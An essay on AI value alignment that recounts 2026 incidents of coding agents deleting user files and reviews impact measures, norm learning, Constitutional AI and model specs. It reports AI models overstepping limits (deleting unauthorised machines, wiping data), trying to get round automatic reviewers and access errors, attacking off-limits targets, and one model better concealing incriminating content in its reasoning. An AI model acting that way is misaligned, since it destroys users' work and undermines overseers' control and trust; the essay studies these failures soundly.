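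### The deletions of summer 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. Within a week, three developers had complained that Sol destroyed their data, Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* for the technology site eWeek. Matt Shumer, an investor, lost nearly all the files on his Mac. He had switched on full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer. Bruno Lemos, a developer in Brazil, said the model had run tests on a live database that they were never meant for, emptying its tables. The third, named Kudish, recovered his data from backups.

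Thibault Sottiaux, head of the Codex team, explained the cause on 16 July in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports", and most involved full-access mode with both the sandbox and the automatic review of risky commands turned off. The model tried to create a temporary folder using HOME, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's personal files. When it cleaned up, it deleted the personal files instead of the temporary ones. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". In Shumer's case, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the command came from a second agent that was reviewing the work.

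OpenAI first responded mostly by changing the model's surroundings. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more safeguards in the software around it, and efforts to steer users towards safer permission settings. He said such deletions were extremely rare. Codex was still running the July versions of the models on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the card. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists reinforcement learning and stricter checks on deletion commands among the later fixes. The source is weak, but if it is right, OpenAI again used a failure as training material.

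The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connects the deletions to an earlier warning in the system card. OpenAI had simulated its employees' coding work and found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. One employee had authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

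Sol knew that it was substituting other machines, so better judgement or a confirmation rule could have stopped it. These remedies are less likely to prevent the HOME deletions, because an agent that believes it is deleting a temporary folder sees no reason to ask.

The reports involve Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes the same kind of confusion, in which the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such reports establish that the problem is real, but not how common it is or which company's agents are safer.

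### Comparison with an impact measure

OpenAI's simulated-user training has several of the parts of an impact measure, in a much narrower form:

| | Impact measure | Simulated-user training | Confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing | The files as the simulated user left them | None |
| What counts as deviation | Lost options, or a changed ability to achieve goals | Reverting one of the user's edits | None; the policy lists kinds of action |
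| Who lists the harms | Nobody, in principle | OpenAI, which chose one kind | OpenAI and outside developers |
| Balance with the task | A weight set in advance | A reward of unstated size | The user decides each time |

The choice of baseline is the closest match to the earlier research. If OpenAI had penalised every difference from the project's starting state, the agent would have had a reason to undo the user's new edits, like the gridworld agent that took the sushi off the belt. Rewarding the agent for keeping the edits avoids this problem, as the inaction baseline does.

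The two methods differ in which changes they penalise. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also penalises changes that the user asked for, so the penalty's weight must be low enough to allow useful work. OpenAI's reward ignores the agent's own edits, so the agent can rewrite 40 files without losing reward, which suits a tool that people use to change things. But the reward also does not protect a folder of old photographs that the simulated user never touched.

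### Rebuilding or repair?

OpenAI has arguably rebuilt the impact measure. Its training has the same aim, to stop an agent from damaging things that its task gives it no reason to touch. The training is also somewhat general. The agent learns to respect an edit because someone else made it, so nobody has to tell it which lines of code matter, and what it learns should apply to projects it has never seen.

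The case against is that impact measures were supposed to cover harms nobody had foreseen, while OpenAI has trained against harms it had already observed. It saw agents reverting edits and trained them not to, then worked on clean-up. Other kinds of damage continued. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes how a Reddit user trying to remove temporary folders lost the contents of a drive because of a misplaced backslash. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had trained with the simulated user. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking a later model to delete unneeded project files and losing 700 GB from the rest of the laptop.

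A general penalty would have penalized both losses heavily without anyone having to list them in advance, but it is less certain that it would have prevented them. In the first case, at least, the agent seems to have made a mistake, and a penalty mainly discourages effects that an agent can predict. Versions of AUP that simulate the future before acting would have the same problem, because an agent that misreads a path will simulate the wrong deletion. Penalties during training might still teach an agent to check a path before deleting anything, while a sandbox limits the damage whether or not the agent checks.

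On balance, the aim was "rebuilt" only for known kinds of damage. The training that OpenAI describes includes no counterpart to the broader aim of a penalty that works without a list of harms.

The cards' passages on destructive actions cite no research on side effects. This is weak evidence that the training did not descend from that research, because OpenAI does credit a published framework, the Instruction Hierarchy, for its training against malicious instructions hidden in text. At least one OpenAI researcher helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, so the company had long known of side effects as a research problem. But it attributes the simulated-user training only to what it saw its own coding agents do.

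## Teaching norms to agents and to language models

OpenAI's written confirmation policy specifies when an agent should stop and ask. People also follow many unwritten rules, and from about 2016 researchers tried to teach such rules to reinforcement learning agents using stories, records of behaviour and a comic strip. Developers of large models now pursue the same aim with long written statements of principle.

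### Norms, preferences and rewards

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe moral norms as ways of acting and states of affairs that society expects its members to conform to. A customer in a pharmacy may prefer to leave without paying, but the norm against theft binds her, and other people may hold her to it, whatever she prefers.

Unlike a norm, a reward can always be outweighed by a larger reward. Arnold and colleagues imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to the agent. The penalty for getting caught stealing is 100. Buying the trinket earns the agent 30, and stealing it earns 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, the agent does better to steal whenever that chance is below 30%. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system that learned from this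 agent would learn to steal too.

Norms can also depend on the past. A woman who walks out of a pharmacy with medicine has done nothing wrong if she paid for it, but a snapshot of her at the door looks the same whether or not she paid. Very different actions can also satisfy the same norm. Arnold and colleagues mention attending to someone in pain, which might mean calling a nurse or holding the patient's hand.

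### Rewards from stories

*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, proposed stories as a source of norms, on the grounds that they reflect the culture that produced them. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, explain how to turn stories into a reward:

1. Combine many stories about the same activity into a plot graph, which records which events must come before others, which never occur together and which are optional.
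2. List every story that the graph allows, in the form of a tree. Each point in the tree stands for one particular story so far.
3. Add the agent's place in the tree to its state, and reward each action that carries the story forward. The reward is larger for events that occur in more of the stories.

They tested this in a gridworld called Pharmacy World, where an agent has to bring home a drug, preferably a strong one that requires a prescription. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drug would steal it, because that takes the fewest moves. The plot graph allowed 213 stories, which formed a tree of 827 nodes. The agent earned up to 10 points for each new event in a story and lost 1 point in every other state.

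After 200,000 practice episodes, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank and bought the strong drug. Each medical examination had a 25% chance of failing. If the first failed, the agent tried a doctor's office, and if that failed too, it bought a weaker drug. It never stole, because stealing wasn't part of any story. But Harrison and Riedl had built the plot graph by hand, so the agent learned the norms they had put into it.

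Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used stories from the public about a bank robbery, which they collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The characters were a robber, a teller and the police, and there were 97 possible actions. When the reward was for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested the robber before he had done anything. When it was for the robber leaving with the money, he emptied the cash register without dealing with anyone. The stories were meant to make him rob the bank in the way that people expect. The method therefore teaches how an activity usually goes, whether it is a harmless one such as visiting a pharmacy or a crime.

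Matching the stories to the agent's actions was also difficult. The system compared the wording of each event with the name of each action and dropped events that matched no action closely enough. It kept 2,936 distinct plots at a similarity threshold of 0.6, but only 52 at 0.7 and three at 0.8.

### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started from records of ordinary behaviour. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they happen to be doing, so a shopping robot could learn manners from people who were jogging or wandering about. Their method adds a term to the task reward:

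- −c₁ × D, if people almost never take the action and the agent takes it more often than they do
- +c₂ × D, if people nearly always take the action and the agent takes it less often than they do
- 0 in all other cases

D is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a policy estimated from the human records, and the designer sets the weights c₁ and c₂. Suppose there are two moves, one of which hurts a baby. People make that move 1% of the time, and the agent makes it 50% of the time. The divergence is about 1.6, so the agent loses about 1.6 × c₁ for making the move.

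In one test, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk. Of the 16 babies in the room, five were crying. The task reward did not depend on the babies, and the robot could choose among 48,620 equally short routes. With ethics shaping, it learned to go round the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it took hardly any longer to learn the way to the milk. In a driving game, the car ran over far fewer injured cats with ethics shaping, and collisions did not change significantly.

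The robot comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from, because it planned ahead. In the milk test, Wu and Lin generated these people's movements with a random walk that obeyed the two rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiments show that an agent can learn a norm that researchers put into the data, which is much easier than finding one in records of real behaviour.

### A comic strip as a source of norms

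In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained language models to tell good behaviour from bad using *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip about two boys that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every sentence about either boy is already labelled. They took 1,387 sentences from the strips of 1995 to 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained the models on half of the sentences.

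The best classifier, based on Google's BERT, labelled 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% before training on the comic. Twenty human participants labelled 81.8% correctly. The classifier did less well on other material, agreeing with human labels for 74.1% of plot points from a 1920s handbook for novelists and 65% of sentences about science fiction. Even the handbook result is weaker than it looks, because another model scored 74.8% there with answers that had almost no correlation with the labels. That model probably gave the more common label nearly every time. With some extra training on each new source, the BERT classifier reached 83.8% on the handbook and 87.4% on the science fiction sentences.

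Frazier and colleagues suggested using the classifier as a normative prior, a general tendency towards acceptable behaviour that an agent brings to any new task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested this in three text games. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns points for stamping forms and misses the chance to earn some whenever he stops to help somebody. In Superhero World, the hero can beat up an informant and shoot the robbers, or take longer by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender.

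The researchers compared two ways of using the classifier. One multiplied the game's reward for an action by the classifier's score. The other, policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the score to re-rank the actions each time the agent chose. In Superhero World, multiplying the reward worked better, and those agents took the peaceful route almost every time. In Clerk World, only policy shaping produced an agent that often helped people, and that agent earned about 40% of the highest score. One likely reason is that helping a customer earns no points in the game, so multiplying that reward by the classifier's score still gives zero.

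The classifier was inaccurate on these games. Workers had written three descriptions of each action, and on average the classifier's ratings leaned towards acceptable for making fun of others and shooting the robbers, and towards unacceptable for walking north, south, east or west. With one of the three sets of descriptions, the superhero mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier misclassified some of them.

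Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues worked on a larger scale in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). They annotated thousands of situations in 25 text adventure games with moral judgements, covering everything from theft and bodily harm to altruism. As a reinforcement learning agent played, a language model trained on people's judgements of everyday conduct judged each action the agent was considering, and the system lowered the Q-value of any action the model flagged as immoral. The agent behaved better and made about as much progress in the games as before.

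### Can inverse reinforcement learning recover norms?

Arnold and colleagues argued that IRL alone could never teach norms. One reason was that it copies bad behaviour as readily as good, as does any method that learns from examples. They also wanted a system to be able to explain its actions, including which norm it was following and what it would have done in other circumstances, and a reward inferred from behaviour does not provide that explanation.

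Their most precise argument concerns history. They give an abstract three-state example that works like a restaurant where a corridor joins the kitchen to the dining room. A robot waiter that enters the corridor from the kitchen must go on to the dining room, and one that enters from the dining room must go on to the kitchen. If the state records only the robot's location, an observer sees it head for the dining room on half its visits to the corridor and for the kitchen on the other half.

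For any reward that depends only on states and actions, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Arnold and colleagues conclude that such a policy breaks the norms half the time, because it always turns the same way in the corridor. That is right if one checks the policy against the demonstrator's visits to the corridor. A robot following the policy on its own would do worse. If it always turned towards the dining room, it would get there once, then shuttle between the dining room and the corridor, going the wrong way every time. A robot that tossed a coin would go the wrong way on half its visits.

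Later theory supports the general point. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, under each of three ways of defining a task, some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind. It also gives efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends such results to more classes of task, including those with several objectives or an attitude to risk.

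Wu and Lin replied that their method can handle norms that involve time because it can keep updating its estimate of what people do. Updating deals with norms that change over the years, which is a different problem. Ethics shaping adds a reward or penalty only for actions that people nearly always or almost never take. In the corridor, people turn each way half the time, so it would add neither.

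Recording in the state which room the robot came from does solve the problem. Arnold and colleagues accept this but object that IRL doesn't determine which parts of the past matter, so somebody has to decide. Recording the whole past would avoid that decision, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice and would have nothing to generalise from.

The objection is sound for IRL alone in a small world with a fixed list of states, but it is much weaker against learned rewards in general. The state of Harrison and Riedl's agent included its place in the story. A language model's state is the entire prompt, including everything said and done in the conversation so far, and neural networks routinely handle prompts they have never seen. The dependence of norms on history therefore can't explain why norm learning didn't reach large models.

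### Norms in temporal logic

Arnold and colleagues preferred to write norms down in a formal language. Two of them developed this idea in Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", so it can express a rule like "do not speak to a person until they have stopped talking". They gave a simulated vacuum robot four norms, each with a weight:

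| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean at all times | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

For each norm, the system builds a small automaton that tracks just enough of the past to tell whether the robot is obeying the norm. The automata's states become part of the robot's state. At every step, the robot may suspend a norm and incur a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The system looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, with later penalties discounted by a factor of 0.99.

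If the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, whereas the penalty for vacuuming would be 200. If it finds broken glass, it vacuums at once despite the damage, because the person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step and the penalty for leaving the glass for even one step would be about 5,001.

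In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting carries an average penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever carries a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of about 104. The robot therefore gives the warning and never cleans up the glass. If the discount factor were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the total would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

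The larger difficulty is that the time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, the robot can keep or suspend them in 2⁴ = 16 combinations at every step. With 20, there would be over a million. The robot also needs complete knowledge of how its actions affect the world.

Somebody still has to supply the formulas. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) tried to infer them from demonstrations. Their program searched for short formulas that the demonstrator obeyed and that random behaviour would break, and it worked in two simple domains. Research of this kind continues in robotics. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) combined temporal logic with demonstrations for simulated robot arms and needed far fewer demonstrations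 than earlier methods. None of the four early approaches is known to be in large-scale use.

### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

Written rules in plain English entered the training of large language models in 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body. Raters tried to trick it into breaking one rule at a time, then judged whether they had succeeded. The researchers used these judgements to train a rule model that estimates the chance that the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation. They then trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning on this estimate together with an ordinary reward model. Raters trying to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

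Sparrow still needed human judgements about each rule. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced most of these in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 principles about harmful answers and started from a model that they had trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a harmful request. In one of their examples, someone wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose.
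2. The researchers show the model its answer with one of the principles, chosen at random, and ask it to criticise the answer.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer in the light of its criticism. The new version says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. The model can repeat the second and third steps with other principles.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.
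5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many more prompts, and a language model judges which answer fits a given principle better.
6. These AI comparisons, together with human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

The AI judge made about 183,000 comparisons for harm, and people made about 135,000 for helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human comparisons alone, and less likely to avoid awkward questions. Developers could now change a norm by rewriting a sentence and running the procedure again. But the method works only if the model has already learned roughly what words such as "harmful" mean. It learns this in pretraining, from text that contains far more stories than Harrison and Riedl could have collected.

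### Training on the principles themselves

Constitutional AI used its principles to produce training data, but the finished model did not have to know them. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model to know its safety policies. They put the relevant policy in the prompt and had the model reason in writing about how it applied to a request. Another model, which was also given the policy, selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the policy and apply it. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a judge with access to the policy scored the model's answers.

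The documents have also grown longer. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long essay addressed to its model, Claude. It explains the reasons for most of its guidance, sets out which considerations should usually take priority when they conflict, and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude helps write training examples based on it and rank possible answers by how well they follow it.

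OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI taught the model to understand the Model Spec by having it work through many varied examples of the principles in real situations. OpenAI trained it separately on harder matters, such as common sense for agents and signs of a mental health crisis. The aim was for the model's judgement to carry over to new situations.

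The card includes three tests of whether the model respects limits without being given a detailed rule for each case. OpenAI built the first two after it finished training Astra.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during extremely hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |

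In the third test, nobody had forbidden the attack, but OpenAI thinks a well-aligned model should know without being told that it is inappropriate. Norm learning had nearly the same purpose. But the improvement can't be credited to the Model Spec alone, because OpenAI changed much else in Astra's training and also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The 19% also shows that the model is still far from reliably respecting a limit.

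On 29 October 2026, eight weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also cut much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for cases that no instruction covers. Astra's system card predates this version, so it can't describe how OpenAI trains models on it.

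### Descent or reinvention?

The developers of these methods trace them to other work. *Constitutional AI* describes its method as an extension of RLHF and counts InstructGPT and Sparrow among the most closely related work. *Deliberative Alignment* contrasts its method with RLHF and Constitutional AI. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 included principles based on Sparrow's rules. OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra's values cites no research, which is weak evidence in either direction.

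The clearest acknowledgement of a link comes from the researchers working on norms. Frazier and colleagues, who trained the comic-strip classifier, named Ziegler and colleagues' work on GPT-2 as the most similar to their own. Al Nahian and colleagues also mention follow-up work that used the classifier to fine-tune GPT-2 to write fewer descriptions of bad behaviour. DeepMind later did essentially the same with Sparrow, scoring its text with a model of norms and training on the score, but the similarity doesn't prove that DeepMind took the idea from this work. Ethics shaping and RLHF also both use the KL divergence, but that is weak evidence of influence because the KL divergence is a standard tool.

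On this evidence, developers of large models probably arrived at written principles independently, through RLHF. They had to tell raters what counted as a bad answer, and those instructions became rules, then prompts for an AI judge, and finally training material for the model itself. Their work shares the aim of norm learning, but its methods made little acknowledged contribution.

### Losses and gains

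A constitution can cover far more than the norms given to earlier agents. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot had four norms, and each additional norm would have multiplied the work of planning. A constitution can address medical advice, flattery and computer security, and a model can apply it to situations its writers never imagined. Anyone can also read a constitution and object to a particular sentence, which is hardly possible with the weights of a classifier trained on comic strips.

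In exchange, developers gave up any formal guarantee. With the vacuum robot's planner, they could determine which norm the robot would suspend, for how long and with what penalty. But that guarantee held only if the robot's model of the world was correct and the weights were sensible. No one can calculate the chance that a language model will break a given principle, so developers have to estimate it from tests.

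A reasoning model can write down which principle it is applying before it acts, which is something like the explanations Arnold and colleagues asked for. But what it writes may leave out the real reason. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning contains and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

The other loss is that company staff, rather than a community, now write the norms. The early researchers hoped to learn norms from the public's stories or everyday conduct, but they seldom did. Harrison and Riedl drew the pharmacy plot themselves, Wu and Lin used simulated people, and the comic strip reflects the views of one American magazine. In 2023, Anthropic tried to involve the public again by working with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. They trained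 an experimental model on the result, and Anthropic later added one of the principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3.

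## Whether the reasons were technical

Perhaps most of the early methods simply couldn't run on a language model. This explanation rests on three premises:

1. Each method that developers passed over needs something they lacked, such as a fixed list of states, an action that does nothing, a planner or a model of how people behave.
2. Learning from comparisons needs only outputs and people to judge them.
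3. Developers can't scale up a method while one of its inputs is missing.

The table compares what each method needs with what a company training a chatbot had in 2022.

| Method | What it needs | What a chatbot developer had in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Demonstrations, an assumption about how people choose, and a planner to work out how someone with each candidate reward would behave | Demonstrations, but no cheap planner |
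| Assistance game | A range of possible goals, a model of how the user responds, and a planner that can handle uncertainty about the goal | No good model of the user and no such planner |
| Impact measure | A safe default action, a description of the world, a way to predict delayed effects, a measure of lost options or abilities, and a well-chosen weight | Almost nothing, since a chatbot changed only the conversation |
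| Norms from plot graphs or temporal logic | A fixed list of states and actions, and a graph or formulas that somebody has to supply | No such list |
| Norm classifier | Sentences labelled as good or bad behaviour | Everything |
| Learning from comparisons | Outputs worth comparing, people to compare them, and a formula for how people choose | Everything |

### Methods with missing inputs

The large-scale demonstrations of the unadopted methods support the explanation, because in each one the researchers either had the inputs the method needed or built them. Google Maps had a complete road network, and AssistanceZero had a simulated player.

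Impact measures have the most demanding requirements. Lindner and colleagues point out that a simulator alone can't predict delayed effects, because someone has to decide how the agent behaves in the simulated future. Turner and colleagues had the simulated agent take one action and then stop, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in the simulation. Similarly, if a coding agent stopped a database to upgrade it, the simulation would show the database staying off permanently, and the agent would lose reward for a harmless step.

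However, the first premise is false for norm classifiers. The comic-strip classifier was a language model, and researchers had already used it to fine-tune GPT-2. The premise is only partly true of IRL, because by 2024 Google DeepMind had a version that doesn't need repeated planning.

The third premise is too strong. A missing input adds work and delay but doesn't rule a method out, because researchers can sometimes build the input. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, made their simulated player with the help of just 18 recorded games.

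### What comparisons and demonstrations reveal

The second premise leaves out the formula that learning from comparisons must assume to link people's choices to their preferences. Because of this assumption, the method could fail for some of the same theoretical reasons as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much each kind of data reveals about a reward function. The analysis identifies which reward functions would still fit unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the algorithm expects.

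Demonstrations from somebody who chooses noisily do not determine when reward arrives or how it is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. Reward can move earlier or later without changing behaviour, as long as the changes cancel out after discounting. If an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 5 and 5. Demonstrations from somebody who always chooses perfectly determine even less about the reward, because they show which action is best but not by how much.

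Comparisons of short clips are more informative. If people's choices follow the usual formula for noisy choices, these comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons of whole episodes again leave some of the timing of rewards undetermined.

A reward function learned from demonstrations can fail when an agent moves to a new environment. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes in the original environment. Its expected reward is 5 whether the outcomes are worth 10 and 0 or 5 and 5, so the demonstrations can't show which rewards are right. If the first outcome occurs 90% of the time in the new environment, the action is worth 9 under the first pair of rewards but still 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned from demonstrations may be wrong by any amount for actions whose effects have changed.

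In theory, comparisons have an advantage, but only if people make mistakes in just the way the formula assumes, with more mistakes when the gap in reward is smaller. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose she ranks three outcomes whose rewards could be 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 2 and 10. She would make the same choices in both cases. But a machine choosing between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two should take the middle outcome in the first case, where the toss is worth 1.5 on average, and the toss in the second, where it is worth 5.

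The theorem about clips also doesn't apply directly to language models, whose raters usually compare complete answers to the same prompt. If the environment stays the same, demonstrations provide enough information to find the best policy, so in principle they would have sufficed for many tasks.

### Wrong assumptions about people

People don't behave exactly as any inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm assumes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the assumptions can be before the algorithm learns the wrong reward. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. One that assumes a common form of noisy choice can still find the best policy if the person takes the best action most often and each of the others occasionally. To rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

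None of the standard assumptions is robust to an error in the discount factor, which measures how much less a person cares about later rewards, or in the effects of actions. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would do little harm, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that this is not guaranteed.

Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to stop for a drink on her way home. The drink is worth 90 points to her, and the hangover, one step later, is worth −100. Her discount factor is 0.9, so stopping is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and she stops half the time. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would value stopping at −1 under these rewards and predict that she stops on only 27% of evenings. Because she stops more often than that, it infers that she likes the drink more, or minds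 the hangover less, than she does.

Here the machine is wrong by only about a point. But if the drink were worth 9,000 points and the hangover took away 10,000, she would behave the same way, and the machine would be wrong by about 100. The size of the error depends on amounts that can't be inferred from her behaviour, so a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a small error.

Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate also cite evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate, although IRL algorithms usually assume they do. Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data, but ran into practical difficulties. However, these theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and some of the bad cases disappear if the designer can rule out implausible rewards. Skalse and Abate mention an experimental study in which a poor model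 of the person led to large errors and a better model led to smaller ones.

Comparisons have a real technical advantage because they avoid part of this problem. Somebody who chooses between two finished answers isn't planning ahead, so the algorithm doesn't need her discount factor or her beliefs about what her actions will do. Developers adopted the method even though it still relies on the assumption that she prefers the answer that is better for her, which is false of raters who favour long or flattering answers.

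Errors of this kind also matter less when the aim is only to reproduce what people do. Skalse and Abate say that a reward used for imitation doesn't have to match anyone's real intentions. Google could check its recommended routes against real trips without knowing why drivers took them. These theorems can't have guided the original choice, because the earliest are from 2022 and OpenAI had been training language models on comparisons since 2019.

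### Simulated users and simulated tools

Since about 2022, language models have been able to supply some of the missing inputs. REVOIR uses one to predict how a user would answer a question, and several recent projects have trained models to simulate users.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that telling an ordinary assistant to act as a user works poorly. A model trained on what real users wrote is more realistic, and assistants did worse when talking to it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used simulated users to train small assistants by reinforcement learning. The simulated user rated each reply from its own point of view, which worked better and took less computation than using a separate judge. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes close to an assistance game. During training, the assistant saw only part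 of the user's request and was limited in how much it could ask. It was then tested with real people.

The inputs for impact measures have improved too. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate software tools so researchers can see what a risky action would do without causing damage. Researchers have mostly used such simulations to test agents, not to train them. The paper also describes a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only hints. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation (AUP) so that any scoring function can replace the Q-values, and adjusts the penalty's weight during use instead of fixing it in advance. These changes address two of the hardest requirements in the table.

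No frontier developer is known to have adopted an assistance game or an impact measure. OpenAI's training with a simulated user rewards coding agents for leaving that user's edits alone, not for working out what the user wants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) didn't lack data for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), since it had a large collection of real conversations that could have served as demonstrations. It used ordinary fine-tuning as the simplest approach and left IRL for future work.

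A defender of the technical explanation could say that simulated users aren't good enough yet. *MIMESIS* (2026), another project that trains them, points out that chat logs record what people wrote but usually not why, and an assistance game depends most on the reason. The objection is fair, but reward models are also poor substitutes for people, and developers use them. A better defence is that there has been little time. Learning from comparisons took five years to get from Atari games to ChatGPT, and realistic simulated users are much newer than that. The lack of adoption by late 2026 is therefore only moderate evidence against the technical explanation.

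### "The Bitter Lesson" and "The Hardware Lottery"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. His examples include chess, where programs built on search overtook those built on expert understanding, and Go, where programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

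Sutton's argument correctly predicts the fate of hand-drawn plot graphs and norms written in temporal logic, but it fits other techniques less well. It should favour AssistanceZero, which is built on search and learning. It should also favour AUP, which uses random goals instead of a list of harms, but OpenAI chose to train against particular kinds of damage it had already seen. Learning from comparisons is an awkward case because it depends on human judgement, which doesn't get cheaper as computers do. On Sutton's argument, automatic checks and AI judges should replace much of that judgement, and to some extent they have.

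Sutton's claim is about the long run, so these cases don't refute it. The change he describes in speech recognition took decades. His examples are also tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as success. In value alignment, much of the problem is deciding what counts as success, and more computing power doesn't settle that.

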